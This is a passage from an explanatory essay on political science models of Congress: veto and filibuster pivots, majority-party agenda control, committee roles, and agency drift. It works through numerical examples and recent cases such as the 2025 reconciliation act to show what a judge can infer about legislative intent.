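In Krehbiel's model, the veto pivot at 67 shapes a bill only if the policy it replaces lies between 67 and 84, and the filibuster pivot at 41 shapes it only if that policy lies between 32 and 41. If the old policy is below 32 or above 84, the median legislator gets what she wants. Two laws passed by the same senators can therefore have different pivots, so a judge can't identify one decisive legislator for a whole Congress. For each law, the judge has to ask how bad the old policy looked to the people who might have blocked the new one.

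### What the majority party controls

Krehbiel argued that the two parties' efforts to influence votes are either negligible or cancel out, in which case policy should end up near the centre of the chamber. Cox and McCubbins (2005), in *Setting the Agenda*, reply that a party can greatly affect policy without changing anyone's vote. In their example, a Democratic majority can block any bill that would move policy to the right. Every bill that reaches the floor then moves policy to the left, most Democrats vote for it willingly, and over a few years policy shifts only to the left.

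Cox and McCubbins compare the majority party to a law partnership. Its senior partners hold the speakership, the committee chairs and the Rules Committee, and in return they must not use those offices to push a bill that would pass against the wishes of most of the party. Cox and McCubbins don't claim that this arrangement always produces much legislation. A divided party will mostly use its power to keep awkward subjects off the floor, while a united one will also use it to pass a programme. They date the arrangement in the House to the rules that Speaker Thomas Reed introduced in 1890.

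Cox and McCubbins illustrate this with the House committee in charge of taxes in 2003 and 2004. By their count, 61 of the 64 bills it reported had Republican sponsors, and the two Democratic bills that passed the House both concerned Burma. This is clear evidence of who got to propose bills but weaker evidence about their content, since a bill with a Republican sponsor may still have been written to suit the median member.

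One objection is that a majority of the House can force a bill out of committee. Cox and McCubbins answer that this is usually too difficult to be a real threat. Members occasionally succeed. In November 2025, a petition signed by 218 members, including four Republicans, forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which Republican leaders had kept off the floor.

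In the version of the cartel model where the majority party can only block bills, the party decides whether a law exists, and the floor median decides what is in it. Every new law in the last column of the table therefore ends up at 50. A judge who accepted this version would have little reason to consult the majority leaders about an unclear clause, because they only let the bill through.

That changes if the party can also prevent amendments. With a status quo of 90, leaders could offer a bill at 71 and forbid changes to it. The president would accept it, and so would the median, since 71 is much closer to 50 than 90 is. Cox and McCubbins accept that majorities sometimes get results like this through restrictive rules. Majorities can also use the threat of delay to force changes in a bill. A judge can at least check for restrictive rules, because the House publishes the special rule under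 which it debated a bill.

### Testing the models on laws and coalitions

The theories predict different numbers of votes for a new law. If the median member were decisive, a bill moving policy from 55 to 50 would pass with 52 votes, and such narrow wins should be common. In Krehbiel's model, no law passes with fewer than 60 votes, and one that has to survive this president's veto needs 67. According to Magazinnik's lectures, a theory of gridlock has to explain the size of winning coalitions and their support from both parties, which the median voter theorem and theories of party government explain poorly.

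The pattern has lasted even though the parties have grown further apart. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), Curry and Lee examined votes on laws enacted between 1973 and 2016 and found recent coalitions nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. For most laws they used each chamber's first vote on passage, taken before negotiations between the chambers. Those negotiations usually broaden support, so this method should have made lawmaking look more partisan than it was.

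They also listed 254 priorities of majority parties from 1985 to 2016, using leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers reserved for leaders, and press coverage, and recorded whether the party got most of what it wanted, some of it, or nothing. Recent majorities failed somewhat more often than the less united majorities of the 1980s and 1990s. When a majority succeeded, it usually had the votes of most of the other party in at least one chamber and the support of at least one of that party's top leaders.

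This is good evidence that a majority party cannot write laws by itself. It fits Krehbiel's theory well, but large coalitions also have other causes. Many laws are uncontroversial, and some members vote yes after losing the fight over a bill's contents. The evidence does not count against the cartel's power to block bills, because a bill that never reaches the floor produces no vote for Curry and Lee to study.

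Krehbiel's theory also predicts that Congress will pass fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wide. For years researchers found little support for this. In *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, Gray and Jenkins (2017) argued that this was because researchers had counted all landmark laws, including those that don't divide liberals from conservatives, such as a law funding cancer research or reorganising a department. The theory is about positions on a line from left to right, so it doesn't apply to these laws. When Gray and Jenkins counted the ideological laws separately, the results agreed with Krehbiel's prediction.

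Their correction seems reasonable because it follows from what the theory is about. But they made it after the earlier tests had failed, and it excludes a large part of what Congress does. For example, the theory would not help a judge interpret an unclear clause in a cancer research act.

Senators filibustered much less often before the 1970s, and mostly in fights like the one over civil rights. A model that assumes a filibuster threat on every bill therefore fits the present Senate better than the Senate that passed the Clean Air Act in 1970.

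### How often the majority party loses

Cox and McCubbins rely heavily on what they call rolls. A party is rolled when a bill passes although most of the party's members voted against it. If the majority's leaders control the agenda, their party should almost never be rolled, while the minority party should be rolled regularly. Curry and Lee accept that Cox and McCubbins showed both patterns in the House, but object that votes in one chamber don't show what became law.

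The 100-senator example shows when this counts as evidence for a cartel. In Krehbiel's model, senators 1 to 67 voted for the bill that moved policy from 75 to 59. That bill would have rolled a majority party with its median at 70. But no new law could have rolled a majority party with its median at 60, even if the party controlled nothing, because in that model senators 41 to 67 all vote the same way on every bill that becomes law.

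The test works better in the House, which has no filibuster. If every bill moved policy to the House median's position at 50, a majority party with its median at 60 would be rolled (most of its members would oppose a bill that passed) whenever the existing policy lay between 50 and 70. A party that avoids such defeats year after year is probably keeping those bills off the floor.

Roll rates can also miss a defeat. After the petition on the Epstein files succeeded, the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. Nearly all Republicans voted yes, so the vote doesn't count as a roll, even though their leaders had lost control of the agenda.

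State legislatures give a wider range of cases. Shor and Kistner report that in Texas, where Republicans have controlled both chambers for more than two decades, about one floor vote in twenty is a "roll" of the majority, in which a few Republicans join the Democrats and outvote the rest of their party. More broadly, they found that Democratic majorities had more influence over the agenda than Republican ones, and they think new theory is needed to explain the difference. If agenda control came only from holding the committee chairs and the speakership, majorities of either party should have similar influence.

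### Party pressure or shared beliefs

If a party's members vote together 95% of the time, their votes alone don't show why. The members may agree with one another, their leaders may have pressed some of them to vote against their own views, or the leaders may have scheduled only bills on which the members already agreed.

Most tests make this worse by estimating each member's ideal point from roll calls and then using the estimates to measure the gridlock interval or the distance between the parties. A moderate who gives in to her leaders on every close vote will look like someone who agreed with them from the start. Clinton objects that roll calls are partly a consequence of what the theories try to explain. He also lists earlier studies that supported the party theory, others that supported the pivot theory, and one that supported neither.

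Chiou and Rothenberg (2003), in *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics*, worked out how large the gridlock interval should be under several assumptions about parties and compared the results with actual gridlock. Models in which parties had no effect or only set the agenda did not explain the gridlock. The models that explained it had united parties and a president who led his own party strongly.

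This result is awkward for both sides, since Krehbiel leaves out party pressure and Cox and McCubbins think agenda control can work without it. In the example, if the president's party held 34 seats and all its members voted to uphold his vetoes, the Senate could not override him. The senator at 67 would no longer be decisive, and the gridlock interval would extend to 80. But Chiou and Rothenberg estimated members' positions from recorded votes, and Clinton names their study among those with this problem.

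Clinton proposed a simpler test, based on which legislators should vote together under each theory. In the cartel model with the party's median at 70, the leaders block every bill that would divide the senator there from the senator at 50. If a researcher estimates ideal points only from the votes that enacted laws, these two senators should have the same estimated ideal point. Krehbiel's model implies the same for the senators at 41 and 67. Clinton ran the test on successful final-passage votes from 1967 to 2000 and found little support for either theory.

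The test is severe because it assumes that these votes reflect what members think of the policy. A senator who likes a bill that is certain to pass can still vote against it to please voters at home, and enough votes like that would separate two members whom a correct theory had grouped together. Still, neither theory should be treated as a formula for identifying the decisive member.

Krehbiel himself has since looked for a middle position. Krehbiel and his co-authors (2015) call theories that give agenda power only to the majority "lopsidedly partisan". They treat these theories as one of two extremes and place their own between them.

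### The budget act of July 2025

Some bills avoid the filibuster. Under budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that dates from 1974, the Senate limits debate to 20 hours and then needs only a simple majority. Republicans used it in 2025 to pass President Trump's tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. They held 53 seats, and Vice President JD Vance could break a tie, so they could lose three senators and still pass the bill.

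Republican leaders lost exactly three votes: Susan Collins of Maine, Thom Tillis of North Carolina and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska held out until the end, then voted yes, and on July 1 Vance broke the 50–50 tie. During the bargaining, her colleagues changed the bill in ways that helped her state. States that made many errors in paying food benefits could delay a new requirement to share the cost, and Alaska's error rate was the highest in the country. A fund for rural health care grew from $25 billion to $50 billion. Alaskan whaling captains could deduct up to $50,000 of their expenses, up from $10,000. The leaders also tried to give Alaska more federal money for Medicaid, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for reconciliation bills.

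With no filibuster and a friendly president, the simplest prediction is that the median senator gets the policy she likes best. Murkowski said after voting for the bill that she didn't like it and hoped the House would improve it. The House passed it unchanged two days later, 218 to 214. She had traded her vote for benefits to Alaska, while the main provisions of the bill stayed where her party wanted them. Krehbiel's model assumes that there are no such local benefits, that there are no parties, and that policies lie on a single line. Magazinnik lists these among the assumptions that might break the model, and none of the three held for this bill.

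Murkowski may not have had to be the pivot. Paul, who objected to the bill from the other direction, said he had offered his vote in return for a much smaller increase in the debt limit, but the leaders preferred to meet Murkowski's terms. And in a 50–50 vote, any of the other 49 Republicans who voted yes could also have defeated the bill by voting no.

Given this history, a court should give full effect to the delay for states with high error rates, because the bill might have failed without it. But the clause covers any state with a high enough rate, and Murkowski's wish to help Alaska is no guide to a doubtful case from another state. Nor does her bargain help a judge interpret an unclear sentence in the tax provisions.

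Ordinary bills still needed 60 votes for cloture in autumn 2025, although Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the filibuster. To end a government shutdown that November, the Republicans had to find eight votes on the Democratic side. In return, the law reversed layoffs that the administration had ordered during the shutdown, and those eight senators were promised a later vote on health insurance subsidies. The promise was not in the text of the law, so a judge who compared successive drafts would find only the first concession.

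### What a judge could find out

A judge could not use the 100-senator model to calculate a bill's position, because nobody can say that an existing policy stood at 75 and not 80, and the prediction is sensitive to such errors. In the range where the veto pivot matters, the predicted bill is twice the pivot's ideal point minus the status quo. An error of 3 points in placing the status quo moves the prediction by 3, and the same error in placing the pivot moves it by 6. On a new subject, such as a technology that no earlier law covered, there may be no agreed status quo.

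The judge can also easily find out whether the bill needed 51 votes or 60, how many seats each party held, whether the president had threatened a veto, and whether an earlier version had failed. From the first three facts, she can work out how many votes the bill's supporters had to find outside their own party. A recent veto or failed cloture vote is the best sign that a pivot limited the new bill, because it shows that somebody could protect the old policy. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, followed a veto of an earlier version. If the bill had passed easily at the first attempt, the median's wishes would be a better guide.

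Then she can compare the failed version with the successful one. The changes may identify a group, such as the 34 senators who upheld Bush's veto, and show which way the bill moved to satisfy some of them. They will seldom identify one person. Many laws pass by wide margins with no earlier failure or late concession, and for those the record may not show a pivot.

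## What committees and their reports reveal about the chamber's intent

When the votes on a bill don't show whose consent it needed, a judge will usually still have a committee report. But the report comes from a few dozen members, and the rest of the chamber may want something different. How well it reflects the chamber's intent depends on why Congress gives committees so much influence. The distributive theory is that committees let members trade influence over different subjects, while the informational theory is that committees find out what policies will do and advise the other members.

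### Committees as a way to trade influence

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, start from the variety of local interests. Farmers, miners and retired people are concentrated in particular districts, and almost no such group has a majority of members behind it. A member can therefore serve her voters only with help from colleagues who care about something else. A trade is easy to enforce when both halves are in one bill, as with the flood walls and dairy subsidies in the earlier example. But suppose one group of members wants dams and another wants a regulatory agency that will protect its voters for decades. Once the dams are built, the first group can vote to weaken the agency. If the second group expects this, it won't agree to the trade.

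Weingast and Marshall think the committee system solves this problem. A member takes a seat on the committee that matters most to her voters and leaves other subjects to other committees, instead of trading votes bill by bill. If members from farm districts control which farm bills reach the floor, a later majority can't easily undo what they have won. As Rodriguez explains, Shepsle and Weingast identified a second source of power in conference, where committee members represent their chamber and can refuse a settlement that includes changes they dislike. This power matters less now that conferences are less common.

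If this theory is right, many committees consist of "preference outliers", members whose preferences on the committee's subject are far from the chamber's. A report on a farm bill would then explain what farm-district members hoped the bill would do.

### Committees as advisers

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, ask why a majority of the House would ever agree to limit its own power to amend a committee's bill. Their answer is that members choose policies without knowing what the policies will do. In their model:

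x = p + ω

Here *p* is the bill, ω is a shock that nobody controls, and *x* is the outcome. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The committee can learn the shock's value through hearings and staff work, but the floor (the chamber as a whole) can't. The floor wants an outcome of 0, and the committee wants one that differs from 0 by a bias, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal.

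Suppose that without a law, pollution will exceed a safe level by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The floor wants to remove exactly this excess. The committee is full of environmentalists and wants pollution to be 0.1 below the safe level. A bill of −0.5 means a cut of 0.5. If the floor knows nothing more about the excess, it orders a cut of 0.5, and its expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

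Now suppose the committee learns the excess and reports it. If the floor believed any figure it heard, the committee would add 0.1 to the truth. The floor would anticipate this and discount the figure, so no exact figure can be credible. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, had shown that in such situations the informed side in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the best report has two messages, "low" and "high", divided at 0.3:

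- After "low", the floor believes the excess is between 0 and 0.3 and orders a cut of 0.15.
- After "high", it believes the excess is between 0.3 and 1 and orders a cut of 0.65.

If the excess is exactly 0.3, the outcome is 0.15 after "low" and −0.35 after "high". Both are 0.25 away from the committee's ideal of −0.1, so it doesn't care which message it sends. When the excess is smaller it prefers "low", and when it is larger it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. The floor's expected squared error is now:

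(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 = 0.37 / 12 ≈ 0.031

Even a biased committee with only two credible messages removes more than 60% of the floor's error. The line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 − 2*b*, so the range for "low" shrinks as the bias grows. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the committee would report a high excess whatever the truth, so its report gives the floor no information. That limit is a quarter of the range of the floor's uncertainty, so a committee with a given bias can be more useful on a subject the floor knows little about.

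"Low" is the more precise message because it narrows the excess to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. If the committee wanted more pollution than the floor did, the line between the messages would fall at 0.7 instead, and "high" would be more precise. In both cases, the floor learns more when the report goes against the committee's leaning.

In the model, the committee's bill is its message to the floor, but a written report would work the same way as long as the floor can rewrite the bill freely. The model also allows a case in which the floor ignores the committee, so the committee has no reason to choose its words carefully. Gilligan and Krehbiel concentrate on the most informative case because both the committee and the floor do best in it. The model has no penalty for lying, whereas McNollgast trust committee reports mainly because lying is penalized. If colleagues can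 punish a misleading report, a committee with a bias above 0.25 might still tell them something.

### Open and closed rules

In the example above, the floor could make any change to the bill. This is the model's version of an open rule, under which members are more or less free to offer amendments. A closed rule forbids amendments, so the floor must choose between the committee's bill and the existing policy. A closed rule can benefit the floor as well as the committee.

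Suppose existing law orders a cut of 0.5 and the excess is 0.9. Under a closed rule, the committee proposes a cut of 1.0, which produces its ideal outcome. The floor would prefer a cut of 0.9, but rejecting the bill would leave an excess of 0.4, so it accepts. Because the committee gets what it wants, it doesn't need to disguise the excess, and the floor can infer the figure from the bill. When the excess is between 0.4 and 0.8, however, the bill again gives only a rough indication of it. On average, the outcome is 0.1 below the floor's ideal, but it is much more predictable than under an open rule.

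A closed rule also makes the committee more willing to do research. The table follows from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas. The last two columns show the highest research cost the committee would accept, in the same units as the losses.

| Bias | Floor's expected squared error, open rule | Floor's expected squared error, closed rule | Highest research cost, open rule | Highest research cost, closed rule |
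|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.088 |

A committee with a bias of 0.10 and a research cost of 0.07 would study the problem only under a closed rule. If the committee would do the research under either rule, the floor is better off with an open rule once the bias exceeds about 0.16.

Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate the model with the House's work on energy in the 1970s. After several sessions without a national energy law, the House created a special committee with its own staff and with members who were more moderate than those of many other committees that handled energy. The House then allowed only that committee's own amendments on the floor, and a law passed. All three steps fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because this is a single case, chosen after it had succeeded.

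The order of events is a problem for the theory, because the House adopts the rule for a bill after the committee reports it. A floor that had inferred an excess of 0.9 would then want an open rule to reduce the cut from 1.0 to 0.9. If committees expected this, they would stop revealing what they knew. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that long-serving leaders and the Rules Committee protect the implied promise because they care about their reputations. This is plausible, but the model assumes the promise instead of explaining it.

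Rodriguez reports two other objections. Morris Fiorina argued that the theory works only if the committee and the chamber are each fairly united, which is unlikely in times of rapid change. Martin Shapiro argued that a committee will select information that helps its bill pass. The model partly accounts for this, because its floor expects the committee to slant what it says. But the committee in the model knows a single number, while a real committee chooses which witnesses to call and which questions to avoid.

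A judge also can't tell from a closed rule which theory is right. In a model by David Baron and John Ferejohn that Rodriguez describes, legislators who are only dividing up benefits choose closed rules too, partly to reach agreement sooner.

### Are committees unrepresentative?

The distributive theory predicts committees of outliers. The informational theory predicts that the chamber will want committees that resemble it, because less biased committees give more useful advice. Weingast and Marshall reported many strongly outlying committees, but *The Committee Outlier Debate*, a review of this research, attributes that result mainly to errors in carrying out their tests. Krehbiel (1990), in *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, used interest groups' ratings of members of the four Congresses elected from 1978 to 1984. With few exceptions, he could not confidently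 reject the hypothesis that a committee and its chamber had the same preferences.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, especially with groups as small as committees. The political scientist Tim Groseclose therefore compared each of ten House committees from 1985 with 20,000 imaginary committees of the same size, which a computer picked at random. He checked how often an imaginary committee's median member was as far from the House median as the real committee's. Espino and Franz (2003) repeated his work in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress* and added a version in which each imaginary committee had the real one's balance of parties. The table shows some of their results.

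| Committee in 1985 | Ratings used | Random committees at least as extreme | Same, with the real party balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | Defence group (ASC) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Appropriations | Chamber of Commerce | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Foreign Affairs | Defence group (ASC) | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Education and Labor | Labour group (COPE) | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Agriculture | National Farmers Union | 28.6% | 32.2% |
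| Interior | League of Conservation Voters | 53.8% | 69.8% |

Armed Services was clearly an outlier, but most committees were not. Out of 21 comparisons, only two gave a figure below 5%, and chance alone would produce one or two. When the comparisons keep the real party balance, the number rises to four, which may be more than chance, although Espino and Franz conclude that this restriction makes no significant difference. In their eight comparisons for the House of 1997, only the renamed Interior Committee stood out, again on conservation ratings.

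These results don't support the informational theory either. Espino and Franz also tested whether committees were closer to the House median than random ones would be, and found almost no evidence that they were. A committee drawn by lot will often have a median fairly near the chamber's, so its advice could still be useful, but these figures are no evidence that the House picked members to get good advice.

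The result for Agriculture is surprising, since farm policy is a standard example of the distributive theory. The ratings may explain it. Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, argue that committees can be expected to be unrepresentative only under certain conditions, and that floor votes are the wrong data for testing this. Interest groups base their ratings largely on such votes. If a city member votes for farm bills in return for help with housing, her rating will make her look pro-farm, and the farm members will no longer look unusual. The trades that the distributive theory describes could therefore hide the evidence for it. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) notes that studies using different measures and methods have reached conflicting results. A judge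 has little reason to presume that committees in general are either biased or representative, and would do better to consider the particular committee and subject.

Both theories could also be true of the same committee. Krehbiel's model places policy on a single line and covers one subject at a time, which he concedes is restrictive. In a paper that Rodriguez quotes, Shepsle and Weingast object that this leaves out trades across bills. Members could get their seats through such trades and still give their colleagues useful advice.

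### Whether members follow the committee

A report is better evidence of what the chamber understood if members outside the committee relied on it. In 1975 the political scientists Donald Matthews and James Stimson proposed that a House member who knows little about a bill follows cues from better-informed colleagues with whom she usually agrees. They interviewed 100 members, who named committee members as an important source of cues. Majority party members looked to the committee's chair, and minority party members looked to the committee's senior minority member. Matthews and Stimson also built a computer model that predicted each member's vote from the positions of likely cue-givers. It correctly predicted about 88% of some 400,000 individual votes from the late 1960s, though a high rate is easier to reach because many bills pass by wide margins and members of a party often agree anyway.

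In a better test, published in 2019, Christian Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session because someone had died, resigned or moved. After they joined, colleagues in their existing networks became more likely to cosponsor their bills. Fong followed the same members before and after the change, so shared opinions are an unlikely explanation. Their colleagues may have been responding to new expertise, as he concludes, but a committee seat also gives a member more favours to offer.

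This research is about whom members follow, and it doesn't show that they read reports. Members usually take cues on how to vote, so a member who votes yes because the chair does may have no idea what the report says about a particular clause. McNollgast compared such a member to a client who skims a contract that her lawyer negotiated. The evidence on cues partly supports the comparison, since it suggests that members trust the committee's judgment that the bill is worth passing, but it doesn't show whether they also accept the committee's explanation of every clause. And if members of the minority party take their cues from their own side of the committee, the majority's report may be weak evidence of why they voted yes.

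### What a judge can learn from a report

If the distributive theory is right, a judge should be wary when a report stretches a bill in the direction the committee's members favor. In the trade that theory describes, the chamber gave the committee control over which bills on its subject reached the floor, but a majority still had to accept each bill. Members didn't necessarily agree to every broad reading the committee put in its report, so a judge who ignores such a reading isn't necessarily breaking the trade.

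Under the informational theory, a judge has more reason to rely on a committee report, particularly if the committee resembles the chamber and the subject is technical. The theory also suggests giving more weight to statements that go against the committee's leaning, so the judge has to know which way the committee leaned. For example, if the committee that wrote the Senate report on the Clean Air Act of 1970 wanted strict regulation, the report's exception for cases with no alternative is more reliable than its passage against deterioration of air quality. The reverse is true if the committee preferred economic growth, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast think.

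In the model, the committee reports a fact about the world, such as how bad pollution will be, whereas a court has to decide what a clause means. These questions are closest when a report describes the bill's effects, for instance by estimating how many firms it would cover. Members who relied on that estimate would have understood the bill to cover about that many firms.

The judge should also check which rule governed the debate. If the floor could not amend the bill, its unclear clauses are more likely to reflect the committee's aims, and the floor accepted them along with the rest of the bill. But with an excess of 0.9 and an existing cut of 0.5, the floor would have rejected any cut above 1.3, because the outcome would have been farther from its ideal than under the old law. The judge should therefore not read the bill as ordering a cut of 1.4, even if the report supports that reading.

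Party control makes a report harder to interpret under either theory. Weingast and Marshall assume that parties place no constraints on their members, and Gilligan and Krehbiel's model has no parties. In practice the majority party controls the committees. By contrast, when Espino and Franz drew committees of 45 members from the 1997 House without regard to party, the minority party controlled 39% of them. The majority party's members also control the content of the committee's report. Suppose a committee's median member wants the same outcome as the floor, but its majority-party members want an outcome 0.1 lower. The tests described above would find no bias in this committee, but its report would have a bias of 0.1.

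The Interior Committee of 1985 may have been such a case. Its median on conservation was unremarkable, but its Democrats were more extreme than nearly all random selections of House Democrats, and its Republicans were almost as unusual within their own party. The two groups offset each other in the median, but because the Democrats controlled the report, it would not have reflected that balance.

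If the majority party runs the House as a cartel, as Cox and McCubbins argue, a chair who misleads colleagues mainly has to fear the party's leaders. They have a strong reason to punish a chair whose report deceives their own members, but less reason if it deceives the other side. Cox and McCubbins also expected the majority party's members on nationally important committees to mirror the party. Espino and Franz tested this for ten committees in 1985 and found none where the Democrats were closer to their party's median than chance could easily explain. A judge therefore can't assume that a majority report speaks for the whole party, let alone the chamber. She can have more confidence in a report that the committee's minority members also supported, especially in the Senate, where most bills need votes from both parties.

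## Who controls a statute after it is enacted

Once a bill is law, agencies and courts decide what it means in practice, and they may move policy away from the bargain legislators made to pass it. When an agency does this, political scientists call it agency drift. According to the congressional dominance hypothesis, agencies have little room to drift because the committees that oversee them usually get what they want.

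Committees hold few hearings on most agencies, and senators usually confirm the people who run them with little debate. Many observers took this as a sign that Congress had lost control. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that it could equally be a sign of firm control. If a committee can influence an agency's budget and appointments and hold punishing hearings, the agency will try not to displease it, and the committee will rarely need to act. Because both theories predict few hearings and easy confirmations, Weingast and Moran looked at how one agency spent its time.

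### The Federal Trade Commission study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws on competition and consumer protection. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and cut back the commission's powers. Many people saw this as Congress finally regaining control of a runaway agency.

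Weingast and Moran's full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), compared the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) cases from 1964 to 1976 with the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. The study measured those views with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gives members of Congress. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. When the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on fur, wool and textile labels.

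They attributed the 1979 clash to a change in the subcommittee's membership. Only two of its fourteen members from 1976 remained in 1977, when it had six members. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, new members were punishing the commission for work their predecessors had encouraged. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had even been chief of staff of the parent committee.

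The history is persuasive about where the commission's programme came from, but the statistics are weaker. They end in 1976, just before the largest change in the subcommittee, so they can't show whether the caseload followed it. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, so the number of cases under it would probably have grown at first whoever sat on the subcommittee. Muris disputed the extent of congressional control in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran defended their study in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986).

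In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe made the broader criticism that the theory never properly explained how a committee makes an agency obey, and that it left out the president, the courts and the agency's own staff. On his account, much of the commission's new energy came from the chairmen whom President Nixon appointed after two outside reports condemned its work in 1969. A correlation between the subcommittee's ratings and the caseload can't rule this out, because senators and presidents may both have been responding to the same consumer movement.

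Even if Weingast and Moran were right, the commission was following its current overseers, not the people who had passed its laws. In 1975 Congress confirmed the commission's power to make general rules for consumer protection. Four years later, a subcommittee with different members punished it for using that power. An agency that always obeys its committee will drift whenever the committee's membership changes. Weingast and Moran also warned that a committee may be quite unrepresentative of Congress, so the drift may not be towards what the current chamber wants.

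### Oversight through complaints

A committee has too little time to check everything an agency does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff look for violations themselves, through hearings and audits. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make it easy for affected groups to complain, and they respond to complaints. A factory owner or an environmental group will notice an unwelcome rule sooner than a senator, and the senator gets credit for helping.

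Complaints save Congress work, but a legislator still has to decide to act on them. Hall and Miler (2008) note that procedures reduce but do not remove the need for such interventions. Committees also continue to carry out patrols, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe them as spending considerable resources on monitoring agencies. Relying on complaints also favours groups organised well enough to notice a problem and complain about it. The complaints go to the members now in office, who may prefer the agency's new policy to the original bargain.

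### Why Congress often can't restore the bargain

A complaint about an agency is of little use unless Congress can reverse the agency or punish it. In the earlier example, the 100 senators moved policy from 75 to 59 against the wishes of a president at 80. If the agency then interprets the new law in a way that moves policy to 45, no bill can restore 59, because 45 lies inside the gridlock interval of 41 to 67. The same is true if a court moves policy to 45.

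Most of these senators would not want to move the policy from 45 back to 59, since the median member, at 50, is closer to 45. The senator at 67 is worse off. The override needed that senator's vote, and the senator would have voted against a bill at 45, so the majority now has a policy that it could not have enacted.

If the agency moves policy outside the interval, Congress can respond, but it will usually end up somewhere other than 59.

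| Where the agency puts policy | Where policy ends up after Congress responds |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50 |
| 38 | 44 |
| 45 | 45 (no bill can pass) |
| 65 | 65 (no bill can pass) |
| 70 | 64 |
| 75 | 59 |
| 80 | 54 |

Only a return to the old policy of 75 leads Congress back to its original bargain. McCubbins and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1989 with a model in which the House, the Senate and the president bargain over two issues at once. Each of the three can veto a bill, so if an agency's change benefits any one of them, no law can undo it. If the change hurts all three, they will agree on a correction, but which correction they choose depends on the policy the agency has put in place.

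They also show how drift can break up a coalition. In their example, a committee chair and a second legislator pass a law together. After the agency departs from that law, the chair's best available deal is with a third legislator. Both original partners end up worse off than under the law they passed, even though both acted sensibly and noticed the violation at once. The example assumes that the agency and the legislators meet only once. An agency that needs money from Congress every year risks more by departing from the law, but cutting its budget also requires a bill, which someone may block.

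### Procedures that protect the bargain

McNollgast therefore argued, in articles from 1987 and 1989, that a coalition should constrain the agency before it acts. If the members know which policy they want, they can write it into the law. Often they can't, because the best policy depends on facts that nobody has yet. They can still specify how the agency must make its decisions, which helps keep the agency to their bargain in two ways.

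The burden of proof affects who benefits when the evidence is uncertain. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, which favours the public. In McNollgast's example of chemicals, the government has to prove that a product is dangerous before banning it, which favours the manufacturer. Funding also affects the information an agency receives. An agency that can pay for its own research, or for poorly organised groups to take part in its hearings, depends less on what a well-funded industry chooses to tell it.

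Second, procedural requirements delay policy changes. Under the most formal procedure, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and then justify its decision from the evidence. The coalition's members can therefore learn of the proposed change and try to stop it while the old policy is still in force.

Delay alone would not protect the bargain at 59, because if the agency announced a move to 45, most senators would welcome it and refuse to stop it. McNollgast argues that members should agree on the procedures at the start, when nobody knows which way the agency will drift and each of them might lose from it. Later they can also use one spending bill to forbid many separate changes, so that each member gives up a change they would have welcomed in return for protection against others.

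McNollgast expect the procedures of a well-designed agency to give a voice to the interests that took part in the original legislative fight, and to "stack the deck" in favour of the groups that the coalition wanted to help. They also expect the procedures to put policy on "autopilot", so that the agency's decisions change without a new law when those groups want something different.

A coalition's bargain is harder to identify when the coalition has settled who will influence later decisions but left the decisions open. Suppose Congress has an agency set safety standards after hearing from unions and employers. If a judge worked out what standard the coalition would have chosen and imposed it, she could defeat a deal to let the two sides argue over the standard before the agency. She would do better to check that the agency had heard both sides.

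### Models with several principals

Moe's complaint that Congress is not an agency's only principal applied less to McNollgast, whose enacting coalition includes the president. But after enactment, the members of that coalition compete for influence over the agency. Moe had found in a 1985 study that decisions of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, varied with the president, Congress, the courts and economic conditions.

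Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott modelled this competition in 1996. They concluded that no single institution controls agencies in general, because an agency's freedom depends on how far apart its principals are. In the 100-senator example, an agency can choose any policy inside the gridlock interval without prompting a new law. If a president at 50 replaces the one at 80, the agency loses some of this freedom because its principals disagree less, even though its staff and statute have not changed.

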